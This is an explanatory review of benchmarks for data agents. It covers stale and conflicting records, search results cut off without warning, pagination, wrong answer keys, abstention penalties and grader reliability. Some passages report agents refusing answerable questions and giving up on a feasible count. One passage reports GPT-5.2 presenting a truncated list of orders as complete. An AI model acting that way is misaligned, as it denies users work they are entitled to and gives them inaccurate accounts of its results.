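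Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 196 failed attempts by cause. In 57% of the attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the agent had a sound plan but carried it out badly. One agent, for example, searched for the text "MALE" and also matched "FEMALE". In another 31%, the plan could not have worked, and in only 11% did the agent use the wrong data. A second model divided the failures differently between plan and execution, but it also classified few as using the wrong data. In *Evals for Data Agents*, a note on a talk by Shankar, Husain (2026) adds that agents often wrote a plan first and kept to it even after the data contradicted it.

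Agents had few chances to pick outdated tables, so this doesn't mean they are good at avoiding them. The benchmark mostly scatters data across systems and seldom includes two versions of the same table.

The hints describe the planted problems, such as two columns that refer to the same books in different formats. Removing them changed each agent's score by four points or less, but the hints helped on some queries and hurt on others. On a dataset of government contracts, agents without hints never discovered that the identifiers were damaged, made fewer tool calls and gave wrong answers. On a sales query, a hint that applied to other queries led an agent to abandon a correct answer.

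Some queries involve old or contradictory records. Most of the ten queries about civic projects depend on what a project's records showed at a particular time, such as its status in the latest report before a given date. GPT-5.5 got only 20% of these ten queries right, and the best agent got 34%. But they also require matching damaged identifiers and extracting facts from text, so the scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from choosing the right report.

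### Corrections that reach only some of the records

*MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores conflicts separately. It simulates 30 team projects, each based on a public paper or report. A language model planned each project's events, such as a colleague sharing a wrong figure, somebody noticing and a third person sending a correction. The researchers turned these events into chat messages, emails, meeting notes, slides and charts, 7,140 records in all. Older records stay in place, so a figure may be right in the latest email and wrong on a Notion page that nobody updated.

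The benchmark has 1,613 questions. Three groups of them concern faulty data:

- Conflicts between sources (212 questions) require the agent to identify a contradiction or decide which value applies. One question asks which deadline holds after a correction.
- Conflicts over time (212 questions) ask for the value at a certain moment or for its revisions, such as what the deadline was at 14:00.
- Unanswerable questions (87) ask for something the records don't contain, such as a cost that nobody measured.

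A separate program searched the records and picked the 10 or 50 that best matched each question, and the model answered from those. The table shows the percentage of right answers for five of the ten models, first with 10 records and then with 50. The first column of scores is for questions that only require finding a stated fact.

| Model | Stated fact | Conflict between sources | Conflict over time | Unanswerable |
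|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.5 / 77.6 | 36.3 / 55.2 | 32.5 / 56.1 | 65.5 / 72.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.9 / 78.0 | 28.8 / 46.7 | 30.2 / 54.2 | 87.4 / 74.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8 / 76.9 | 27.4 / 49.1 | 28.8 / 50.9 | 74.7 / 80.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.1 / 73.9 | 22.6 / 35.8 | 20.3 / 38.7 | 75.9 / 71.3 |
| Kimi-VL-16B | 56.3 / 57.5 | 11.8 / 15.6 | 14.2 / 9.9 | 10.3 / 13.8 |

Much of the difficulty with conflicts probably comes from the search. On average, it found only 41% of the necessary records when it returned 10 records, and 57% when it returned 50. If the search finds an old Notion page but not the email that corrects it, the model can't detect the conflict. This would explain why the extra records raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 19 to 24 points on conflicts, but by only 10 on stated facts.

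Conflict questions may also be harder because they often need several records. Across all question types, on questions that needed only text, GPT-5.6 Sol got 83.3% right when one record was enough and 51.5% when it needed two or more. Many records are images, which the models read less well.

A model can have the right record and still choose the wrong value. In one project, a team moved a deadline from September 1 to September 2, and both dates stayed in the chat history. The model correctly gave the current deadline, but when asked for the deadline just before the change, it gave September 2 again. In another case, a revised memo corrected a count of interviews from 43 to 34 and added a new row with the value 23, while a Notion page still had 32. When asked for the value in the new row, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34 instead of 23.

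The deadline example also shows that a conflict over time differs slightly from stale data. An agent that always picked the newest value would avoid stale data but fail questions about the past. Outdated copies matter more in the conflicts between sources, but Lee and colleagues don't report how often they led to wrong answers.

### Faults left behind by business events

SynthCorp, a platform by Zhang and colleagues at Google, produces databases and documents by simulating a company's work day by day. Some events are routine, such as daily sales and weekly audits, and others are disruptive, such as a new accounting policy or a change to a table. Each event can affect several tables and documents, so a memo about a change matches what happened to the data.

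One simulation covers 14 days at a coffee shop. On day 3, the shop starts recording which milk customers choose. The database then contains an old copy of the sales table that no longer updates and a current table in which the milk column is blank for all sales before day 3. From day 10, staff drinks are free and appear as zero-dollar sales. Memos explain both changes.

This can mislead an agent. Suppose the shop sells 100 drinks a day, 20 of them with oat milk. The current table then has 1,400 drinks, but only the 240 oat drinks from the last 12 days are recorded as oat. An agent that divides 240 by 1,400 gets an oat share of 17%. The correct share is 20%, which is 240 out of the 1,200 drinks sold since the shop began recording milk.

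Other events can mislead an agent in different ways. A daily summary appears alongside the individual sales, so an agent that adds up both will count the revenue twice. In a simulated logistics company, an auditor freezes a copy of the invoices on day 12, and the nightly copy of the bank transactions stops updating on day 18.

A hidden log records every operation and the reason for it. SynthCorp uses the log to write and check a program that computes the answer to each question. One check adds rows to a frozen copy of a table. If this changes the answer, the program was reading the wrong table.

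One question about a simulated bank requires ranking its districts by "Net Deposit Inflow". The agent must look up the term in the bank's codebook, which defines it as money in minus money out, excluding loans and interest. Regular transfers are blank in the column that identifies loans and interest. A plain SQL filter for "not a loan" would drop all of them, so the query has to handle blanks explicitly.

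Zhang and colleagues generated seven companies and 256 questions, and tested three models with increasing access to information. These are the percentages of right answers:

| Access | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table descriptions only | 54.6 | 41.9 | 33.3 |
| Plus one document found by search | 71.2 | 56.2 | 42.3 |
| Agent with search tools | 86.6 | 76.6 | 54.6 |
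| Agent with files and a command line | 88.8 | 77.7 | 47.1 |

Access to the documents mattered a great deal because they contain rules that the tables don't. With files and a command line, more than half of Opus's failures were only differences in format, such as giving a name where the answer key had an identifier. Counting such answers as correct raises Opus's score to 94% and DeepSeek's to 90%. In some of the remaining failures, the agent read a partial or outdated table instead of the official one, but the paper gives no separate score for this.

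These scores are much higher than those on MMEnterprise-Bench, partly because the agents could keep searching. The documents were also unusually helpful. 91% of the facts an agent needed came with the exact name of a table, column or code, and 93% of the documents contained pieces of SQL. SynthCorp also discards any question whose answer depends on a change that left no trace in the data or documents. Real companies document their data less thoroughly. At OpenAI, for example, Xu and colleagues found that assumptions about how fresh a table is were often only in the code that built it.

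Even with good documents, Opus consistently failed one question about a retail chain with more than 1,000 tables. The question asked for several figures as of August 21, including the number of Bronze members in the loyalty program. On August 26, the chain had reassigned some members and overwritten their old levels, so the current table gives 880 Bronze members. A history table, which lists when each level was valid, gives the correct number, 826. Opus answered 880 in all 12 runs. The history table appeared in a tool response in two of those runs, but Opus never queried it. The other seven columns of its answer were right every time.

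The first draft of the answer key made the same mistake. The models that checked it found the August 26 change in the log and corrected the key. A person who saw only the final database could easily have missed the change and marked Opus's answer as correct.

SynthCorp also produced some stale data by accident. In the simulated bank, the payroll event calculated balances from an account table that lagged behind the list of transactions, so the balances didn't add up for about 8% of the account-day pairs the team checked. This didn't affect the answer keys, which SynthCorp computes from the finished database, but it shows how easily ordinary business software can create stale data.

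### One company on successive days

Eon, the company behind the Era by Eon Benchmark, supplies simulated companies and answer keys to clients, so it has a commercial interest in the approach. Its software generates a company from a few settings, such as industry and size, and a starting number for the random choices. The same number always produces the same company. Simulated versions of products such as Salesforce, Zendesk and Slack each show part of the company's data.

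The design allows a direct test of staleness. A company is empty on day 0, has its full history on day 1 and gains another day of changes on day 2, and the software recomputes the answers each time. A researcher could ask the same question on days 1 and 2 and see whether an agent repeats a saved answer that is no longer right. The comparison that Gruenbaum and colleagues published doesn't include this test, because it used one company at a single point in time.

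The published comparison also leaves out most of the dirty data. Eon adds inconsistent capitalization, placeholder text and "near misses" (rows that meet all but one of a question's conditions) to the company's internal databases. But the tested questions used only the simulated versions of Salesforce, Zendesk and Gong, a product that records sales calls.

Nine models answered 33 questions three times each. For one question, the agent has to find the total recorded call time of the customer with the most valuable open sales opportunities. It has to identify that customer in Salesforce, then match the customer's contacts to calls in Gong by email address, because Gong doesn't show Salesforce's identifiers. Two of the questions have no answer, including one about a customer satisfaction score that none of the systems stores.

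The models got between 42.4% and 76.8% right. This table divides the 99 runs of five models by outcome:

| Model | Correct | Wrong answer | Refused an answerable question | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 17 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67 | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66 | 0 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 42 | 41 | 14 | 2 |

With so few questions, most of the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Only three of the 36 differences between pairs of models remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and all three involved GPT-5.4 Mini. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had almost the same accuracy, but Sol gave 17 wrong answers and GPT-5.5 gave none. A company that acts on the models' answers would probably prefer GPT-5.5, although it gave no answer in a third of the runs.

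The models did well on simple filtering, answering 92.6% of questions correctly, but very poorly on questions that require checking every record. No model correctly answered a question about the median time to resolve a support ticket. The limits of 40 tool calls per question and 8,000 characters per response may have contributed to this. The models scored 7.4% on questions the paper labels "temporal", which involve calculations with time rather than outdated records.

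### Choosing a version and admitting a gap

None of these benchmarks reports a score for stale data alone. The table shows what each one tests and reports:

| Benchmark | Outdated records | Contradictory records | Absent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Agent Benchmark | In some queries, no separate score | In some queries, no separate score | Not tested |
| MMEnterprise-Bench | Part of the conflict questions | Scores for conflicts between sources and over time | Separate score |
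| SynthCorp | In some tasks, no separate score | In some tasks, no separate score | Not tested |
| Era by Eon | Possible, but not in the published comparison | No separate score | Two questions, no separate score |

Only MMEnterprise-Bench allows a direct comparison between choosing among conflicting versions and admitting that data are absent. Eight of its ten models did better on unanswerable questions than on either type of conflict, with both 10 and 50 records. The other two were small models that did badly on all three question types.

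This doesn't show that the models are good at recognizing missing information, because a model that always declined would score 100%, and Lee and colleagues don't report how often the models declined questions they could have answered. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best score on unanswerable questions with 10 records (87.4%), but it scored only 34.5% on questions that ask for an interpretation of the evidence, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Perhaps it declined more often in general. With 50 records, its score on unanswerable questions fell by almost 13 points, possibly because the larger set contained more material that looked like an answer.

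Gruenbaum and colleagues do count needless refusals. Across the nine models, agents refused in 99 of the 837 runs with an answerable question (about 12%). But the test has only two unanswerable questions, so it provides little evidence of how often agents invent an answer. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 can't have invented any, since neither gave a wrong answer.

The models in MMEnterprise-Bench also declined to answer far more often than those tested by Shi and colleagues, who deleted data from files or added contradictions and found that the best model averaged only 24%. The two studies differ in both scoring and task. Lee and colleagues made some of their unanswerable questions by changing a name or condition in an answerable one so that no record matched. With Shi and colleagues' files, the agent could often still calculate a number from the remaining data. Agents in companies will often be able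 to do the same, since an outdated or incomplete table still returns numbers.

In the failures over the deadline and the loyalty program, the question was about the past, but the model gave the latest value instead of the older one that answered it. Two examples don't show that models generally do this, but companies often ask such questions, for example when they compare this month's customers with last month's. An agent that always used the latest value would get them wrong even if every table were up to date.

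## Search results cut off without warning

Even when a company's records are current and consistent, an agent can give a wrong answer because the search tool returned only the first ten matches. None of the simulated companies described so far has a separate score for this. The best-documented failure comes from CoreCraft, a simulated online shop for computer parts that Surge AI released in February 2026. Surge AI supplies training data to AI developers and also uses CoreCraft to train agents, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents still have a lot to learn.

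### A shop with a ten-result limit

In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), a customer support agent has 23 tools for looking up and changing a shop's records. The shop has more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including customers, orders, warranty policies and support tickets. To match real company data, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues included flaws such as conflicting timestamps, incomplete records and limits on search results "that do not signal truncation". The order search returns at most ten orders per call.

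The agent can't request the next page of results. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta et al., 2026) reproduces the definition of the shop's customer search, which has filters for name, email address and loyalty tier, and a limit that defaults to 10, but no page number or cursor. The order searches that Surge AI has published use a date range and a limit, also without a cursor. To see more orders, an agent has to run a different search, for example over earlier dates.

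Experts wrote a rubric for each task, and a language model grades the agent's response against it. The agent passes only if it meets every criterion, so one wrong count can be enough to fail. Mehta and colleagues tested 17 configurations of leading models, and the best passed 30.80% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 did better with more reasoning effort, reaching 42.6% on Surge AI's *Leaderboards*. The scores on Surge AI's *Benchmarks*, a newer version of that page, are far higher:

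| Model | Scores from | Tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | February 2026 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | February 2026 | 29.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Late 2026 | 74.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Late 2026 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late 2026 | 80.5 |

The newer page doesn't mention whether the tasks have changed. The number of tasks probably hasn't, because all the newer scores and 15 of the 17 in the paper correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 195. A change in the tasks themselves would matter because scores depend heavily on which tasks are chosen. At the same high effort, GPT-5.2 passed 61% of the 150 tasks in Ritchie and colleagues' study but only 29.7% of the set in the table.

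These scores don't measure how well agents handle truncated results, because the tasks also cover refunds, compatibility checks and emails to customers. Gemini 4 Carbon still fails about one task in five, but it is unknown whether truncated searches cause any of those failures.

### Ten orders, back to November 18

One task asked GPT-5.2 to find all of a product's orders in November. The model set the search's limit itself, and the tool returned exactly ten orders, the oldest from November 18. GPT-5.2 reported them as the complete list without searching further. Mehta and colleagues take the fact that the model set the limit as proof that it knew about it, though a model may also fill in such a field out of habit.

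The response showed signs of being cut off, since the number of orders equaled the limit and none were from the first 17 days of the month. If the product had sold at a steady rate and had only ten orders all month, the chance that all ten fell in the last 13 days would be (13/30)¹⁰, or about 1 in 4,300. Sales were probably not steady, since Black Friday falls in late November, and the product might have been new. But one search for orders before November 18 would have shown whether there were any. The agent had enough steps to run it, because Surge AI allowed up to 1,000 per task.

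Mehta and colleagues write that this failure recurs across models, but they don't report how often.

An agent can also recognize that results are missing and still fail to get them. In another task, GPT-5.2 had to find the most popular of four motherboards, based on fulfilled orders over two months. It ran one search for each motherboard, and each search returned ten orders. This time the model realized that the true counts could be higher, but it decided that counting them was impossible and told the user to ask the product manager for a report.

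Claude Opus 4.6 solved the same problem by searching again for orders older than the ones it had already seen. These were its searches for one of the motherboards:

| Dates searched | Orders returned | Oldest order returned |
|---|---|---|
| October 1 to December 1 | 10 | November 9 |
| October 1 to November 9 | 10 | October 20 |
| October 1 to October 20 | 1 | – |

The last search returned fewer than ten orders, so Opus inferred that it had reached the end. Together, the three searches returned 21 orders, about twice as many as the first alone.

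This method can miss or repeat orders where one search ends and the next begins. Suppose the shop took three orders on November 9 and only one fit in the first response. The agent never sees the other two if the next search excludes November 9, and it gets one order twice if the search includes that day. The safe approach is to include the boundary day and remove duplicates by order number.

GPT-5.2's refusal was better than its November answer because the model told the user that the count was missing. But the records were available, so it should have fetched them. Even without another search, it could have given an estimate and labeled it as one. The ten latest orders for one motherboard went back only to November 9, while those for another went back to October 20, so the first had been selling about twice as fast in recent weeks. The other two motherboards were in between, so the first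 was probably the most popular.

GPT-5.2 did better in a task where a field was missing. It and Gemini 3 Flash had to check on December 1 whether a customer could still return an order. The shop allows returns for 21 days after delivery, but the order record had the status "delivered" and no delivery date. GPT-5.2 used the shipment search to find the date, November 13, so the customer still had three days left. Gemini treated November 5 as the delivery date, apparently because the shipment's identifier contained 251105, and drafted an email telling the customer that the return period was over.

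### How strong a warning is a full page?

Mehta and colleagues call it a "strong contextual signal" of truncation when a search returns exactly as many results as its limit allows. Whether they are right depends on how many matches such searches usually have. A tool with a limit of ten returns a full page whenever there are ten or more matches, so if N is the true number of matches,

P(truncated | full page) = P(N > 10) / P(N ≥ 10)

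Suppose N is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100. Of these numbers, 91 produce a full page, and 90 of those are greater than ten. The chance that a full page is truncated is therefore 90/91, or about 99%.

This assumption makes large counts as common as small ones, which is unrealistic for a small shop. A geometric distribution with a mean of 5 makes zero the most likely count and each higher number 5/6 as likely as the one before. Under this distribution, the chance that a full page is truncated is 5/6, or about 83%, and it is the same with a limit of 20 or 50. An agent that always accepted full pages would miss an average of five orders per full page.

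The warning is weaker when counts are more predictable. If customers order independently at a steady rate, averaging five orders a month, N follows a Poisson distribution, in which counts far above the average are rare. A full page is then slightly more likely to be complete than truncated:

| Distribution of N | Chance of a full page | Chance that a full page is truncated |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely from 0 to 100 | 90% | 99% |
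| Geometric, mean 5 | 16% | 83% |
| Poisson, mean 5 | 3% | 43% |

So a full page is usually a strong warning. Even at 43%, the agent should check, because one more search takes little work and full pages are rare in that case. The agent doesn't need to check if it already knows how many matches there are, such as when it searches for the members of a ten-person team.

An agent that gets ten results can suspect that more exist only if it knows the limit is ten. If a tool instead cuts responses at a certain length, it might return 37 records, a number that doesn't suggest any are missing. A field such as Stripe's "has_more" shows whether there are more results, so the agent doesn't have to guess.

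### Coding agents and the second page

When a tool does offer a second page, agents may still not request it. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, studied the logs of their own middleware, which connects coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor to project trackers, code hosts and other services. The middleware shortens tool responses that exceed a length limit. Some tools often returned long responses. For example, 28% of requests for the changes in a proposed code update returned more than about 8,000 tokens. No agent in the logs ever used a pagination cursor to request the rest of a shortened response.

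It is hard to know how far this finding generalizes, because Petrova and colleagues observed it only in their own middleware. Two other teams gave them statistics from separate logs, but those covered the order of file-search results, so they couldn't confirm the finding. The paper also doesn't give the number of shortened responses, so it is unclear how many opportunities the agents had to request the missing results. And it counts only requests with a cursor, which would exclude Opus's searches over earlier dates, even though they retrieved the missing orders.

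Some agents may also have had no reason to go past the first page of results, since a coding agent often needs a single file and can stop if it finds it there.

If agents read only the first page, it matters which items are on it, and Petrova and colleagues tested whether their order matters too. They used 500 real bug reports from Python projects, and the right answer for each was a file that programmers had changed to fix the bug. A text search produced up to 50 candidate files per bug. In the original search order, the right file came first in 24.2% of cases. Sorting the files by how closely the words in their paths matched the bug report raised this to 35.0%. Adding other signals, such as file age and folder depth, lowered it to 30.2%.

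The team then took 100 bugs for which the right file was on the list and asked five models to pick it out. In the original order, the right file came first for 50% of these bugs, compared with 70% to 72% after sorting. The models' accuracy, in percent, hardly changed:

| Model | Original order | Sorted by keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.8 | 93.0 |
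| GLM-5.1 | 93.3 | 90.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3 | 87.3 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 81.8 | 82.5 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and two of the five models did slightly worse with the sorted lists. The models could usually find the right file wherever it was on the list. But for 221 of the 500 bugs, the text search missed the right file, so reordering the results could not have helped. Petrova and colleagues conclude that it matters whether an item is on the first page, but not where it ranks there.

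The evidence on rank is weaker than it looks. The prompt told the models that the right file was on the list and that they should ignore the order, which an agent's instructions normally wouldn't include. More than half of the lists had five files or fewer, so the models had little to search through. In the hardest cases, where the response budget was smallest and the original order did not put the right file first, sorting raised accuracy from 79% to 83%, so rank may have a small effect.

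The conclusion about presence rests mostly on logic, since a model that chooses from a list can't choose a file that isn't on it. The team never tested this by removing the right file from a list.

When a query limits its results, an item appears on the first page only if it ranks high enough among all the matches. In the November case, the first page held only the ten most recent orders, so the agent didn't see any earlier ones there.

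### When the tool announces the cut

Some programs tell the agent when they have cut off a response, so it doesn't have to infer this from a full page. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, looked for such notices in 600 published runs by coding agents, which used two open-weight models and two agent programs. Out of 56,164 tool responses, 518 contained a notice. That is less than 1%, but 367 of the 600 runs had at least one. Most notices also advised the agent on what to do, such as search for something more specific:

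| Notice | Cases | Agent narrowed its query next |
|---|---|---|
| With advice | 468 | 76.9% |
| Without advice | 50 | 44.0% |

No agent repeated the same command, and only one ended its run immediately after a notice with advice. So these agents usually acted on notices that results had been cut off, especially when the notices included advice.

The difference between the two rows is probably not due to chance, but the advice may not be the only cause. Nobody assigned the notices at random, and the notices without advice may have come from different commands or a different agent program. The collection also leaves out runs that reached their step limit or that the program stopped early, so agents that got stuck on long responses may be missing. Kumar and Pandey could not tell whether the narrower queries found what the agents needed.

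An agent can also narrow a search too far. In CoreCraft, Claude Opus 4.6 searched the shop's help articles for advice on a cooling problem, using phrases such as "cooling fan not starting". The tool returned only articles that contained the exact phrase, so all six searches found nothing. A search for "fan" would have found a relevant guide.

Kumar and Pandey's results appear to conflict with those of Petrova and colleagues, who found that agents went straight on to their next reasoning or editing step after a truncated response. One possible explanation is that the agents in Kumar and Pandey's runs got a truncation notice and those using the middleware didn't, but Petrova and colleagues don't report what notice, if any, the middleware gave. Running the same searches with and without a notice would test this, but neither these two studies nor the CoreCraft team did so.

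### Finding one file or counting every order

Of these sources, only CoreCraft had agents search business records with an unannounced limit on results. It shows that leading models could make this mistake in early 2026, but not how often they made it. The coding studies show how agents react when a response is too long, but a coding agent usually has an easier problem than an agent that has to count orders.

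A coding agent looking for one file can narrow its search and ignore everything else. If it picks the wrong file, a failed test may reveal the mistake. An agent calculating November revenue needs every order, and no error appears if four are missing. Narrower searches help only if together they cover the whole month.

When a tool limits how many results it returns, an agent can still get a complete count by splitting the search until each part returns fewer than the limit. Suppose the limit is ten and a shop has 14 orders in November. A search for the first half of the month might return eight orders and a search for the second half six. Both numbers are below ten, so the agent can add them and be confident that neither search was cut off. If one half had returned ten, the agent would split it again.

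Ritchie and colleagues describe a task in which GPT-5 looked for customers who play games by searching all of August's orders one day at a time. They call this a failure of common sense, because searching for gaming products would have been quicker. But when each search returns at most ten results, going day by day is a reliable way to see every order, as long as each day has fewer than ten.

Splitting a search into smaller ones requires a filter that divides the records, such as a date range. The customer search that Ritchie and colleagues reproduce has no date filter. If an agent searches for gold-tier customers, gets a full page of ten and can't raise the limit, it may have no practical way to find any others. It can then report only that there are at least ten.

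## How far the scores can be trusted

Besides the agent, a score depends on the answer key, the scoring rule, the grader and the choice of questions. Errors in any of these four can change which agent looks best.

### Wrong answer keys

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited two popular tests of SQL writing. An AI agent checked each example by running its own queries on the database, and SQL experts reviewed every error it reported. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, the test set that Dutta and Moharir used, and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow.

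In about 58% of the flawed examples, the people who wrote the answer key had misunderstood the data. One database lists both schools and school districts, but its documentation called the column that distinguishes them "unuseful", so several reference queries about schools didn't exclude districts. Another reference query sorted lap times as text, which puts 11 minutes before 2 minutes. Some examples counted as flawed only because the question was ambiguous.

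To measure the effect on rankings, the team checked a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that needed changes, and reran 16 agents. An agent called CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Many agents had similar scores, so a few points could move them several places. One agent's score fell partly because it had made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answer key.

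Wrong answer keys also distort measures of confidence, because they make an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. Auditors had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. When Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left these tasks out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the agents' stated confidence matched their results better.

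Dirty data make it harder to define a correct answer key. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas, 2025) gives the example "What ages do people have?" A query could include or omit blanks, and list each age once or once per person. These queries all return the same list only if the table has no blanks or repeated ages. Otherwise, whoever writes the key has to choose one. Ma and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by computing their answers before they damage the data, but that is fair only if an agent can undo the damage.

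### When it pays to answer

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −c for a wrong one. An agent whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect this many points from answering:

p − c(1 − p)

The expected score from answering is greater than zero only if p > c/(1 + c). With c = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with c = 4 it is 80%. An agent that is 70% sure should therefore answer when c = 1, where it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, but abstain when c = 4, where it can expect 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 points.

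Plain accuracy sets c = 0, which makes the threshold zero, so even a wild guess is better than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the agent believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

The choice of c can reverse a ranking. In the Era by Eon test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 69 right answers and 17 wrong ones, while GPT-5.5 gave 66 right answers and no wrong ones. Sol is slightly ahead on accuracy, but with c = 4 it scores 1 point and GPT-5.5 scores 66.

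*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) used c = 4 to compare three products that answer questions from a collection of documents. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products.

| Product | Accuracy | Declined to answer | Score with c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.79 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.86 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.77 |

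For 18 of the 1,000 questions, the documents didn't contain the answer. Gemini's product answered these anyway in 98.1% of trials, compared with 22.2% for OpenAI's and 16.7% for CustomGPT.ai's. The penalized score counts any such answer as wrong, even if it is true. OpenAI's product would still come first without that rule.

The right value of c depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which varies between companies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends stating the threshold in the question, so that the model can adjust its caution to match. Do Rosario and colleagues didn't tell the products about the penalty, so they measured how cautious the products were without that information.

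### Why faulty cases need clean twins

An agent that warned about every dataset would catch every planted fault. To expose this, a test needs to pair each faulty case with a clean one that has the same question and the same data without the fault. The agent should answer the clean case without a warning. With equal numbers of faulty and clean cases, an agent that always warns or never warns scores 50%.

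False alarms do more harm when faults are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions involve a fault, and an agent warns in 90% of the faulty cases and 10% of the clean ones. It gives 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones. About two thirds of its warnings are false, so users may learn to ignore them.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents withhold conclusions that an analysis can't support, using "no-go" cases paired with matched "go" cases. Experts confirmed the benchmark's label for 39 of 40 no-go cases but only 16 of 20 go cases. The sample is small, but go cases are probably harder to confirm, because a reviewer has to rule out every possible fault rather than find one.

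Researchers can also check what a trivial agent would score. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks. It passes some of them because the right response is to refuse a refund, and the grader mainly checks that the database hasn't changed.

### Three kinds of grader

Suppose the right answer is 1300 dollars, as in the shop example. An exact match, a keyword search and a language model with a rubric can grade the same response differently:

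| Response | Exact match | Keyword search | Language model, if it judges well |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1300" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "1.3 thousand" | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "Either 700 or 1300" | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Exact matching often rejects right answers. *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026) notes that a different column order or data type can cause a rejection. Jin and colleagues found that agents fail seven Spider 2.0-Snow questions unless they delete quotation marks, which the questions don't tell them to do. Exact matching can also accept a wrong query that happens to return the right result. To prevent this, Jin and colleagues added rows to the databases for six questions.

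Keyword matching is more lenient, sometimes too lenient. The programs that grade answers in the Data Agent Benchmark look for the complete right answer anywhere in the response and ignore any false claims around it. An agent could therefore pass a question about which books in a category have perfect ratings by listing every book in that category. Ma and colleagues accepted this weakness to keep the grading automatic and repeatable.

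Refusals and caveats are harder to grade by matching words because an agent can phrase them in many ways. This affects DiscRun-Bench, which scores caveats separately from values but finds them by keyword. *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses a language model to recognize refusals because earlier methods based on text similarity missed many of these phrasings.

Language models grade well when the question is narrow. In *AgentNLQ* (2026), a model that compared query results with known answers agreed with people more than 97% of the time. Models do worse on questions that require more judgment. When Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 classify why agents failed, its labels fully matched a person's in only 20 of 30 cases. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among people on a rubric with verifiable answers, but only 58% and 66% as high on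 two subjective ones.

Agreement between several models is weak evidence that they are right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made models agree more with one another but not with people. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) found that a model grading SQL invented criteria when it could see the rows a query returned, and that hiding the rows fixed the problem. However, one model in that study caught every error that the researchers had identified in the answer keys for BIRD's financial questions, so models can help to check answer keys.

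Small grading errors add up when an agent must meet every criterion, as in CoreCraft. If a grading model judges each criterion correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass a perfect response graded on ten criteria only 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰).

A score's reliability also depends on whether the grader checks the agent's steps or its final report. Dutta and Moharir found many right answers that came from invalid queries, which a check of the answer alone would miss. But a check of the steps can be too harsh. Experts read the reports from 32 no-go runs that had failed *DMAIC-Bench*'s automatic check and found that 15 had left out the invalid result or used an acceptable substitute.

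### How many questions are enough

If each of n queries is an independent draw, the 95% margin of error for a score of 57% is

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / n)

The first version of the Data Agent Benchmark had 54 queries, which gives scores a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way. The current version has 104 queries, and the margin for GPT-5.5's score of 57% is 9.5 points.

The true uncertainty is probably larger, because queries on the same dataset share its difficulties. GPT-5.5's scores on the 17 datasets range from 0% to 100%. Treating the datasets, rather than the queries, as the random sample gives a margin of error of about 15 points.

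Comparisons between agents can be more precise, because they all face the same queries. GPT-5.5 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by five points, but applying the same method to the differences between their scores on each dataset gives a margin of about eight points. The lead could therefore be due to chance, and nearly half of it comes from one dataset.

Repeating a question adds less information than asking a new one. Do Rosario and colleagues asked each of their 18 unanswerable questions three times and treated the 54 trials as independent, which gave a confidence interval of 13% to 35% for OpenAI's score of 22.2%. If the product responded the same way all three times to each question, the interval would be about 9% to 45%.

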